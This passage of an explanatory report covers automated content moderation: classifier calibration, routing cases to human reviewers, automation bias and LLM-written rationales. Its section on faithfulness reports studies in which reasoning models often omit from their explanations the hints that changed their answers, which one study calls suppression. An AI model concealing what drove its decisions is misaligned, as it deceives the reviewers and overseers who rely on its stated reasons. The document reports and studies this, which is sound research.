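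Precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic, mattered most. Adding the participants' rules made the model more precise on both sites. The combination was also more precise than keywords alone on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was much worse there. Even when Lai and colleagues counted only predictions above 0.93, just 58% of the model's reports on Reddit were correct.

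Some of the most useful rules were based on words that weren't swear words. On Wikipedia, a rule based on "you" worked well because the model was good at distinguishing personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word. Explaining the model with a list of the words it relied on most let people write rules faster but did not make the rules more precise. On Reddit, people who saw the list wrote less precise sets of rules than those who saw only predictions, apparently because it steered them towards a common swear word that Reddit users also put in harmless comments.

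The participants were paid amateurs, and the experiment did not focus on how many toxic comments the rules missed. Keywords are also a crude way to divide up content. A platform could instead divide it by language, type of account or kind of penalty. For example, software might remove repeated advertising from week-old accounts without review but send the same posts from established accounts to a person. Moderators can understand and dispute a rule like that without knowing anything about scores. Their views are worth seeking. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of their model on a Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

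### Deciding when an LLM needs help

Platforms typically reserve LLMs for grey areas such as sarcasm and complex harassment, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). A platform then has to decide which of these difficult cases to send to a person.

The obvious method is to send people the decisions in which the LLM is least confident, but how well this works depends on the model. Hu calculated the error rate that would remain among the software's decisions if people reviewed the least confident half. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 4.4%, compared with 13.6% for all the model's decisions. For OLMo-2-7B, about a quarter of the decisions left to the software would still be wrong, even after people had reviewed half of the total.

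In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second, much simpler model to predict when an LLM's verdict is wrong. This model uses the probabilities behind the verdict, the confidence the LLM states in words, and two extra answers the LLM can give instead of yes or no. One means there is too little evidence, for example because a video has no transcript. The other means the policy doesn't clearly cover the case.

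The researchers tested nine LLMs on short videos in 12 languages, and seven of them on English texts as well. On the texts, the method worked best with GPT-4o mini. The standard approach, which uses the gap between the LLM's two most probable answers, sent 331 of roughly 900 cases to people. The new method sent 148 and was also better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. The results for videos were mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the number of cases sent to people fell from 90 to 20, but the method became worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones on a measure that gives both equal weight. Sending fewer cases to people may therefore just mean that more of the software's mistakes go unreviewed.

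Most of the team works for Zefr, a company that sells moderation technology, and their estimates of money saved are too high. Their formula counts the savings from mistakes that reviewers catch twice, because it correctly assigns those mistakes no cost but then also subtracts their cost from the total. The numbers of escalated cases are more reliable.

The two extra answers may be the most practical part of the method. An experienced reviewer may be able to find missing evidence, but if the policy is unclear, she can only guess, and the next reviewer may guess differently. Cases with unclear policy should therefore go to the people who write it. This would have been a good way to handle the speech in the Pakistani parliament, since the public rules at the time did not cover threats in news reports.

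A platform may also want people to decide cases on which reasonable people disagree. Yadav found that the cheap commercial model's confidence was useless for finding these. The model scored the comment "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" at 0.96, but only 59% of raters had called it toxic. A better method was to ask the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and check whether it was unsure about several of them. This worked on the original collection of comments but barely beat chance on hate speech from another platform.

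When the aim was to reduce costs, the ranking reversed. The model's ordinary confidence worked better, and the six questions did no better than picking comments at random. In Yadav's example, removing a comment with a probability of 0.5 costs 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing the most disputed comments saves nothing. A platform may still want a person to decide them, because users deserve a considered judgement on a contested question. It should then set aside reviewers' time for that purpose, since a system that minimises costs won't.

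### When scores mislead

A classifier's performance can drop when posts differ from the ones in its training data, a problem engineers call distribution shift. After an earthquake, for example, a classifier might mistake thousands of rescue videos for gore. It may give them high scores, as the model in Lai and colleagues' experiment did with harmless Reddit comments, so they may not fall in the range sent to reviewers. The platform needs someone who can suspend automatic removals under the gore rule in the affected region until reviewers have looked at a sample.

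Coded speech causes the opposite problem. If a group starts using the name of a fruit as a slur, the classifier gives its posts low scores and reviewers never see them. Kath and colleagues point out that people can't label examples fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate. LLMs can generate artificial training examples, but somebody first has to notice the new meaning. That person will often be someone the slur targets, so user reports of hate speech should sometimes reach a human reviewer even when the score is near zero.

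Low scores are also misleading when a post falls outside what a model was built to detect. Google's ShieldGemma, a moderation model whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of the harmful items in Hu's comparison. A platform that treated ShieldGemma's low scores as a general sign of safety would leave up a lot of content it wanted to remove.

Moderation software also works much worse in some languages than in others. According to EFF, documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta indicated that the company's tools for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the tools' deletions of Arabic content were wrong, since they could hardly have deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts. The figure is several years old, but EFF reports that researchers in the region still complain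 of excessive removals.

Overall figures can hide such a gap. Suppose a tenth of the posts that a classifier scores at 0.9 are in Urdu and the rest are in English. If 94% of the English posts and 54% of the Urdu posts are violations, the overall rate is 90%. The classifier looks perfectly calibrated, although an Urdu post scored at 0.9 is only slightly more likely than not to be a violation. The platform should check each language separately and send Urdu posts to people until the scores improve.

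Even that check requires reliable labels. A 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which EFF cites, found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired so few people who speak them. If the people checking the classifier don't understand the language or dialect either, they may repeat its mistakes and conclude that it works well. Companies therefore need to hire people who speak it before they calibrate the classifier.

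Many people also mix languages within a sentence. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a simple safeguard. The system processes both the mixed-language post and a plain English version, and the post goes to a reviewer if the two lead to different actions. A platform would have to produce the English version itself, and a poor translation could cause disagreements. Agreement is only weak evidence that the decision is right, since the software may make the same mistake on both versions.

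### YouTube without its reviewers

In 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic forced platforms to change this division of work quickly. YouTube sent many of its reviewers home in March. It chose to rely more on software rather than remove less, knowing that this would take down some videos that broke no rule, according to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). For violent extremism and child safety it accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. To soften the effect, it generally did not issue strikes (warnings that count against a channel) when software had removed a video without human review.

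YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 5.6 million the previous quarter, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and videos reinstated on appeal rose from 41,000 to 161,000. The share of appeals that succeeded therefore doubled, from about 25% to about 50%.

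YouTube's video removals and the appeals against them both doubled from one quarter to the next in 2020, so users appealed about 3% of removals in each quarter. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) presented the doubling of appeals as a result of the switch to software. Its comparison with early 2020 also makes the rise in removals look unusually steep. Removals were about 27% higher than in the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020).

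The higher success rate of appeals is good evidence that YouTube removed more harmless videos than before, as it had predicted, but it doesn't show how many. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4% of all removals. If the other removals had been wrong as often as the ones that users appealed, 50% of all removals would have been wrong. The true share is probably somewhere in between, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but many of them don't.

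The figures also can't isolate what the missing reviewers would have contributed. YouTube broadened its automated removals at the same time as it cut back on human review, and people may have uploaded different things during a pandemic. The best evidence of the reviewers' value is YouTube's statement that, in ordinary times, they cleared millions of videos each quarter that its software had flagged. The removal figures also don't measure how many violations stayed up, so they can't show whether the extra removals were justified.

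In the worked example, if a shortage of reviewers raises the cost of a review from 0.2 to 0.5, the software's threshold for removing posts should fall from 0.95 to 0.875, and its threshold for leaving them up should rise from 0.2 to 0.5. A platform that responds mainly by removing more is choosing to treat missed violations as the worse mistake, which is easy to defend for child safety but much harder for swearing.

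## Assessing an automated flag

A reviewer has to decide how much a flag should count. She will confirm wrongful removals if she trusts it too much and leave real threats up if she trusts it too little. Working through each flagged post in a fixed order reduces both risks, mainly because she judges the post before she sees the score.

In one invented example, a woman posts a screenshot of a text message that reads, "I know where you park. Next time you won't walk away." Her caption is, "My ex sends me these every night and the police do nothing." The sender's phone number is visible, and the platform's threat classifier scores the post 0.94. In another invented example, a stranger comments on a journalist's holiday photo, "Lovely front door, number 14." The classifier scores the comment 0.08, but the journalist reports it.

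### What a score means

Even with a well-calibrated classifier, about six in every 100 posts that score 0.94 break no rule, and the reviewer doesn't know whether this post is one of them. The score also isn't evidence of what the woman meant. Most people who post such words may be making threats, but the caption shows that she is receiving them. The stranger's comment contains no violent words, so it scores low. But the journalist has never published her address, which makes the comment alarming, and the classifier has no access to that fact.

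A score can also depend on factors unrelated to the rule, such as language. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, often gave the same content a higher score in German than in other languages.

Repeated flags from one model add almost no evidence that a post breaks the rules. In the earlier example, about 31% of the classifier's flags were right. If a second, fully independent classifier with the same error rates flags the same post, the probability of a violation rises to about 95%. If the first classifier flags it again, the probability stays at about 31% because the same model has processed the same content, much as happened with the 45 flags on the speech in the Pakistani parliament.

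Two real classifiers usually fall between these extremes, because a company may train both on the same labelled posts, which leads them to share some mistakes. User reports can also be less independent than they look, for instance when fifty people report a post because someone in a group chat asked them to.

### Six steps for one post

The reviewer should:

1. view the post and its context while the score is hidden;
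2. name the exact rule that the post might break;
3. list what would have to be true for it to be a violation;
4. look for exceptions;
5. make a provisional decision and record it;
6. compare it with the flag and account for any disagreement.

The context includes the caption, the conversation around the post, who posted it and where they are. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) points out that a hand sign that means approval in the United States is offensive in Brazil. A reviewer who starts with the score tends to look for evidence that justifies it and stop when she finds it. With the screenshot, she would find a violent sentence immediately and might never read the caption. With the comment about the front door, she might conclude from the score of 0.08 that there was nothing to find, and not check whether the same stranger had written to the journalist before.

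The second step matters because a post can comply with one rule and break another. The screenshot may not be a threat by the woman, but it does reveal someone's phone number. If the reviewer doesn't name the rule, she may decide the post isn't a threat and overlook the number. Or she may remove the post because of the number but leave "threat" as the recorded reason. The platform then gives the woman a false explanation and trains its classifier to treat victims' screenshots as threats.

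She should choose the rule before the software suggests one, because a plausible suggestion is hard to disregard. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts in a simulated feed and pick the provision of German criminal law that each post broke. One group worked without AI. A second saw a single provision highlighted, with a short reason. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected.

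When the AI favoured the wrong provision, 46% of the people who saw a single suggestion still chose the right one, compared with 74% of those who saw several sets of arguments. Wrong advice misled people most when it named a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech, and least when it named an irrelevant one. The participants were ordinary users and each received only one piece of wrong advice, so professional reviewers may do better. But a platform's rulebook also has many rules that are easy to confuse.

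For the third step, suppose the rule forbids users to threaten an identifiable person with physical harm. The reviewer must establish that the words express an intention to do harm, that the user makes or endorses the threat, and that the target is a real person. The screenshot doesn't meet the second condition. The comment about the front door meets the third, but whether it meets the first depends on what else the stranger has written. Without such a list, she judges by how closely a post resembles a threat, much as a classifier does, and starts to see violent words as sufficient. She can also use the list to see what she still needs to find out. If she can't establish what the user intended, she should escalate the case rather than rely on the score.

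Exceptions come next because a post can meet every condition on the list and still be allowed. The reviewer should consider whether:

- a news outlet is reporting the words;
- a satirist is exaggerating them to mock the people who use them;
- the user is quoting them in order to condemn them;
- members of the group that a slur targets are using it about themselves.

Reviewers who skip this step wrongly remove posts by the people with the most reason to repeat abusive language, including its targets. They also misjudge content unrelated to abuse. Platforms frequently delete feminist and queer content as "nudity", according to HIIG, a German research institute. Reviewers must still check that the exception applies, because labelling a terrorist group's recruitment video "news" doesn't make it journalism.

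She then records a provisional decision and a brief reason. Otherwise, she can't tell later whether she changed her mind because of something in the post or because of the number beside it.

The screen should reveal the flag only after that. If the reviewer disagrees with it, she should look for a specific cause. She may have missed text that appeared for one second in a video, in which case she should watch that part again and reconsider. Or she may know something the software had no access to, such as what a nickname means locally. If the only new information is a high score, she should keep her decision, or ask a second reviewer if the possible harm is serious. If she skips this comparison, she will keep missing the same things, and the engineers won't hear about the software's mistakes.

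An experiment on toxic conversations with chatbots supports looking for specific cues. In *COMPLLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) showed 232 people conversations that one demographic group of raters had already labelled. The participants' decisions matched the majority of a wider pool of raters 50% of the time with the label alone, 48% when they also saw a prediction from a model that performed well on the task, and 61% when they instead saw a list of cues that the first label was likely to have missed. The participants were lay people who found the task very hard, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a professional would be. But a platform that wants the comparison to help its reviewers should show them which words or frames led to the flag, if it can do so reliably.

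### Shortening the steps for clear cases

Few posts need all of these steps at full length. If a post is an exact copy of a scam advertisement that the reviewer removed yesterday, the second, third and fourth steps together take a couple of seconds, and she can enter her provisional decision with one keystroke.

Reddit's moderation records suggest where reviewers can safely take shortcuts. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million actions by volunteer moderators and bots in 24 communities over five years. It classed a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, had taken conflicting actions on it. Spam and formatting violations made up a larger share of the undisputed cases than of the disputed ones. The opposite was true of trolling, the publication of private information, and "brigading", where a group descends on someone else's discussion.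 The user's intent is hard to judge in several of these more disputed categories, so a reviewer needs to work through the full list of conditions and exceptions.

Reviewers should look at the whole post even in easy cases, and the score should stay hidden from them. A case should count as easy only if the post itself makes it clear. If a platform lets reviewers take shortcuts whenever the score is above 0.95, they will examine the software's most confident mistakes least carefully. Reviewers should also go through every step before a severe penalty, such as disabling an account, however obvious the violation seems.

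### The evidence for deciding first

In the best-known test of this idea, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one with fewer. They analysed the answers of 199 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but in a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the most important ingredient.

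Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before they saw the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three designs were meant to make participants think first. Another group had no AI.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that make people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
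| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three think-first designs. These designs reduced the harm from wrong advice without losing the overall benefit of advice. Most of that harm remained, though, as people without any AI did much better on the same questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than having to click a button. Part of the case for having moderators record a decision first is practical, because the platform can then see when they change their minds.

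Choosing ingredients isn't much like moderation, and the participants had neither training nor responsibility for the outcome. A reviewer also knows that something put the post in her queue, so hiding the score can't make her first judgement fully independent.

Professionals may be harder to mislead. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 English posts each. A third of the posts came without an explanation, a third with the rule they had supposedly broken, and a third with the offending words marked. One post in ten was harmless, and another one in ten broke the rules but, in the two settings with explanations, came with a wrong one. The explanations didn't significantly change the moderators' accuracy, even on those posts. One reason may be that most moderators, by their own account, looked at the rule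 text only when in doubt.

This is encouraging, but overall accuracy is a weak measure here because someone who confirmed every flag would have scored 90%. Without explanations, the moderators' individual scores ranged from 73% to 92%. Some of the decisions marked as mistakes may also have been correct, because the answer key came from crowdworkers.

### Whether people and software do better together

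Steps like these can improve a reviewer's use of a flag, but they don't guarantee that she and the software together will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, it expressed the differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

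On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), which moderation usually involves.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

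| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel review task is closer to moderation than the bird task, and its result should worry a platform whose reviewers check flags for fake reviews. A reviewer who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling software that usually can. With a joke about local politics, she may be more like the people who were good at identifying birds, and so better able to judge when to trust the flag.

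These averages come mostly from outside moderation, the experiments varied widely, and the AI was older than today's LLMs. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about dividing cases between people and software beforehand. It also measured only performance, and a user still has a claim to have a person hear her appeal even if the software is more accurate on average.

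A platform can still apply the main finding by comparing reviewers' unaided decisions with the software's, for each rule and language, before it assigns reviewers to a queue. The comparison should use posts that would reach the queue, because reviewers may do worse than the software on all content but better on ambiguous posts.

### Too much reliance and too little

Knowing that a tool is biased doesn't necessarily help people resist it. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to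 repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done.

A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third received grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received grades from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the second model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

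The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair model, and they favoured men when they used the discriminatory one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which published a summary of the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Yet the same professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever model they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Although the professionals followed the advice too little to gain from it, the biased model still changed whom they favoured.

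These results carry over to moderation only in part. A recruiter in the experiment couldn't check how many sums an applicant would do, while a reviewer can read the post. The discriminatory model was also the more accurate one, so following it was in the participants' financial interest. But reviewers can face a similar conflict if their employer rewards them for agreeing with the software. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

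Distrust of a classifier can cause serious harm in moderation. Suppose a threat classifier is right about nine out of ten posts in a reviewer's queue, but one morning she sees it flag three obvious jokes. She remembers the jokes because they were absurd and forgets the dozens of correct flags. She starts to dismiss its flags quickly, and that afternoon she clears a death threat.

Good advice can also correct a reviewer's own biases, a benefit lost if the reviewer rejects advice on principle. Li and colleagues asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Without advice, participants were biased in several ways towards the merchant, the more powerful side. Suggestions labelled as AI-generated reduced most of these biases but strengthened a few. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance from real moderators' judgements,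 so the advice was probably better than an ordinary model's.

A platform can counter reviewers' distrust of a tool by showing them how accurate it has been in checked samples for the relevant rule and language, rather than leaving them to judge it by the mistakes they remember. It should ask reviewers for a specific reason both when they override a flag and when they change their own decision to match one. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

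But a good record may encourage complacency. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues from the case of recruiters that people have less incentive to try as AI becomes more accurate, so they can make worse decisions with a better tool. A reviewer should therefore make a provisional decision before she sees either the flag or the record.

### When reviewers disagree with each other

Judging a flag wrong requires knowing the right answer, and moderators often disagree about what that is. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which moderators judged old comments from large Reddit communities. Pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% of the comments in one study and 23% in the other. Moderators' judgments differed more often from what had actually happened to the comments, at 26% and 28%. These moderators were volunteers. Paid reviewers with detailed instructions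 might agree more often, but platforms don't publish the figures needed to check.

Suppose every case has a right answer, and two equally accurate reviewers make mistakes independently. If each is right with probability *q*, they disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). A disagreement rate of 23% then means each is right about 87% of the time, and a rate of 13% means about 93%.

Suppose a reviewer who is right 87% of the time works with software that is right about 90% of the posts in her queue. They will disagree on about 20% of the posts, and the software will be right in 57% of those disagreements. If a second reviewer of the same quality, who hasn't seen the first decision, also disagrees with the software, the chance that the software is wrong rises from 43% to 83%. This calculation assumes that the reviewers and the software make mistakes independently. If both reviewers miss the same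 local reference, their agreement is weaker evidence that the software is wrong.

A reviewer who rejects a flag is much more likely to be correct in a queue where most flags are false, like the one in the worked example. There, the same reviewer has a 94% chance of being correct when she rejects a flag. She should therefore be more willing to overrule that classifier than one whose flags are usually correct.

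Many disagreements have no right answer because the rule doesn't settle the case. In the Reddit records, about one action in seven belonged to a disputed case, and bots took part in nearly half of the disputed cases. In 93% of those where a bot acted first and a person last, a person approved the content immediately after the bot removed it. This figure covers only disputed cases, so it is not an error rate for all the bots' removals. It may also not hold elsewhere, because many of Reddit's bots use simple word filters and the 24 communities, which had chosen to publish their records, were mostly political or controversial.

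Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as correct. They found that moderators who reversed a human colleague had on average 51 days' more experience, and they see this as experts correcting novices. But a moderator may act last because they have more authority rather than better judgement, and this method would still count their decision as correct.

Venire, a system built by Koshy and colleagues, predicts which cases moderators will disagree on and recommends that several of them vote on those cases. In one version, moderators can't see how colleagues voted until they have voted. In a simulation with a large collection of comments rated for toxicity, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. With a real Reddit rule and a smaller set of ratings, reaching that consistency required sending 60% of cases to a panel, and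 few moderation teams have enough moderator time for that.

A platform can at least record contested cases separately from software errors. If two careful reviewers disagree about the comment on the journalist's front door, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and the score of 0.08 doesn't prove that the classifier made one. The people who write the policy need to decide whether letting someone know that you have found her address counts as a threat. Until they do, retraining the classifier on either reviewer's answer would apply that reviewer's guess to all users' comments.

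## Using reasons written by a language model

An LLM can give the reviewer a rationale as well as a score. The rationale names a rule, quotes part of the post and explains why those words break the rule. She can compare each of these claims with the post, which makes a rationale easier to check than a score. But a fluent rationale for the wrong verdict can also persuade her to abandon a correct one.

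### How a model produces a rationale

The platform's software first assembles a prompt, which usually contains the policy, the post, any context the platform chooses to include, and instructions on the form of the answer. For example, the platform might request a verdict, the number of the rule, the offending words and two sentences of reasons. The model then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the prompt and on what the model has already written of the answer.

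The model works only from the prompt and its training. If the platform leaves the exception for news reports or the caption under a video out of the prompt, the model's rationale will probably not account for it, even if the rationale sounds sensible.

When a model gives its verdict first, it generates reasons to follow that verdict, so they tend to defend it. Reasons given before the verdict can influence it, though they don't always. Reasoning models also generate a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but a platform may show reviewers only the answer.

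A model can also write reasons for a decision it didn't make. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (Yadav, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia, and asked LLMs to explain why such posts should be moderated. GPT-4o mini, one of the models that wrote explanations, was only about 54% accurate at predicting the censorship. A platform that asks a model to justify a removal will nearly always get a justification, so having one is no evidence that the removal was right.

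### Right, supported and faithful

A reviewer can check whether the model's verdict is right, whether its stated reasons support the verdict, and whether those reasons reflect what led the model to it. Researchers call reasons that meet the third test "faithful". A model's output can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

A woman posts a screenshot of her ex's threats with his phone number visible, and the model recommends removal because she is threatening someone. The verdict may be right, since the post reveals a private number, but the reason is wrong because she received the threats. If the model cites the phone number instead, the verdict and the reason are both sound, but the reviewer can't tell from the stated reason whether the threats produced the verdict. An engineer could check by blacking out the number and running the model again. If it still recommends removal and gives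 another reason, the number wasn't decisive.

The reviewer can decide this case without knowing whether the rationale is faithful, because she can check the post against the rule herself. Faithfulness matters more to the people who monitor the system. Suppose a model removes rude posts in one dialect but leaves up equally rude posts in another, and gives incivility as the reason for each removal. Each rationale looks acceptable by itself, so reading even a thousand of them might never reveal the bias. To find it, someone has to rewrite the posts in the other dialect and compare the verdicts.

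### Do models disclose what influenced them?

Researchers test whether a model's explanations are faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint, such as a statement that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint has influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. When Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

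*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered 498 questions on academic subjects in 41,832 runs, and the hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did, so a platform can't assume that a larger model gives a more faithful account of its reasoning.

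Models disclosed some influences much less often than others. They acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that invited them to agree with the user 53.9% of the time. A moderation prompt can easily contain similar hints. If it includes a count of 40 user reports or a classifier score of 0.94, the LLM may base its verdict partly on that signal but cite only the words of the post. The reviewer would then mistake the verdict for an independent opinion. Platforms should leave such signals out of the prompt, for the same reason that they should hide the score from the reviewer at first.

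Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hints. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but part of it may arise because final answers are usually much shorter than the chains of thought and leave out most of their content. Either way, someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements.

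These rates depend on how researchers classify the cases. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. That is enough to change the ranking of two similar models, but not to explain a 50-point gap between the best and the worst.

Reasoning models seem to give more faithful reasons than other models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mentioned the cues that influenced them significantly more often than non-reasoning models did. This creates a trade-off for platforms, because non-reasoning models are cheaper to run on millions of posts.

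These tests show that models often leave out a known influence, but none involved moderation, so they don't show how often models do this when explaining moderation decisions. Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to people monitoring a system. For example, if a chain of thought treats a user's Arabic name as a sign of extremism, engineers have found a serious fault. But they can't conclude that names have no effect just because no chain of thought mentions them.

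### Explaining from a record

A system can also base its explanations on a log of what it did. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for Reddit, built from several small language models called experts. One version has an expert for each of seven communities, trained on that community's moderation decisions, and another has an expert for each of five kinds of violation, such as incivility or spam. The system weights the experts by their relevance to a comment and combines their votes. GPT-4o then turns the log of weights and votes into an explanation.

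The explanation has three layers. In the paper's example, the summary recommends review for hate speech and includes a "low consensus" warning, so a moderator who reads only this layer still learns that the system's decision is uncertain. The next layer shows that the "Civility and Respect" expert had the most weight (0.35) and that two of the five experts agreed. The last shows the system's own decision to remove the comment, its confidence of 0.58, and two suspicious phrases, "go back to your country" and "lmao".

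Goyal and colleagues checked 120 of these explanations by hand, and all of them matched the log. If the 120 were typical, the true failure rate is probably below about 2.5%. The explanations are useful as faithful reports of how each expert voted, but they can't show why, because the log doesn't record reasons. GPT-4o picks out the suspicious phrases after the vote, so they may not be the words that affected it.

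An explanation can also be a perfectly accurate description of a wrong decision. On 30 communities that the experts hadn't learned from, the best version scored 0.72 and GPT-4o alone scored 0.52 on a measure that combines false alarms and missed violations, where 1 is perfect. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped moderators decide, which they list as a limitation.

### What reasons do to people's decisions

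Reasons can make people agree with an AI more often without making them more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people do three kinds of task with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

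Overall accuracy can hide this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 flags, of which 90 are right. Without rationales, she confirms 85 of the right flags and rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so 91 of her decisions are correct. With rationales, she confirms 89 of the right flags and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, so 91 are still correct. Her accuracy is unchanged, but the number of wrongful removals she confirms has doubled from 4 to 8, so the rationales have made her worse at her job if her job is to catch them.

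The Snapchat experiment described earlier found no such harm among professional moderators, and a modest gain in speed. Calabrese and colleagues tested "structured" explanations, which mark the relevant words in a post and label them. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" is tagged as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. These explanations saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time of about 18 seconds. "Generic" explanations, which gave only the rule, saved no time.

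That saving comes to about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts, but it varied between moderators. With structured explanations, 36% became significantly faster, 12% became slower, and the rest did not change significantly. All those who slowed down had worked with the tags in the first round, when they were still getting used to the material. Most moderators (84%) preferred the structured explanations to the generic ones.

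Human annotators provided the correct explanations, and Calabrese and colleagues created the wrong ones with simple rules and then edited them by hand. They didn't use a model's explanations because the best published model got only about half of them right. The experiment shows what good explanations could do, but provides little evidence about explanations written by an LLM. Some moderators noticed the mistakes and complained, even though only a fifth of the posts had wrong explanations.

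ComplLLM trains an LLM to show people evidence that an earlier recommendation missed. Guo and colleagues define the value of a cue as how much adding it to the recommendation raises the accuracy of the best possible decision. If a comment is already labeled "toxic" because of a swear word, pointing out the swear word adds nothing, but pointing out that the user is quoting somebody else might change the decision. In training, the model earns a reward for cues that add information in this sense, and no reward for a cue that isn't in the text.

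Guo and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance for the experiment described earlier. Each participant judged seven conversations with each of four kinds of help, and only the cues from ComplLLM made people more accurate. With cues from another method, which picks features that predict toxicity but ignores the earlier label, accuracy was 48%, no better than with the label alone. So relevant evidence probably helped people only when it added information that the label didn't already reflect.

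This method could still fail on the exceptions that matter most in moderation, because it discards cues that occur too rarely in its data to measure well. A journalist quoting a threat may be one such cue. The method also chooses cues to complement a particular classifier's recommendations, so a platform that replaces its classifier would need to train the model again.

### Comparing three formats

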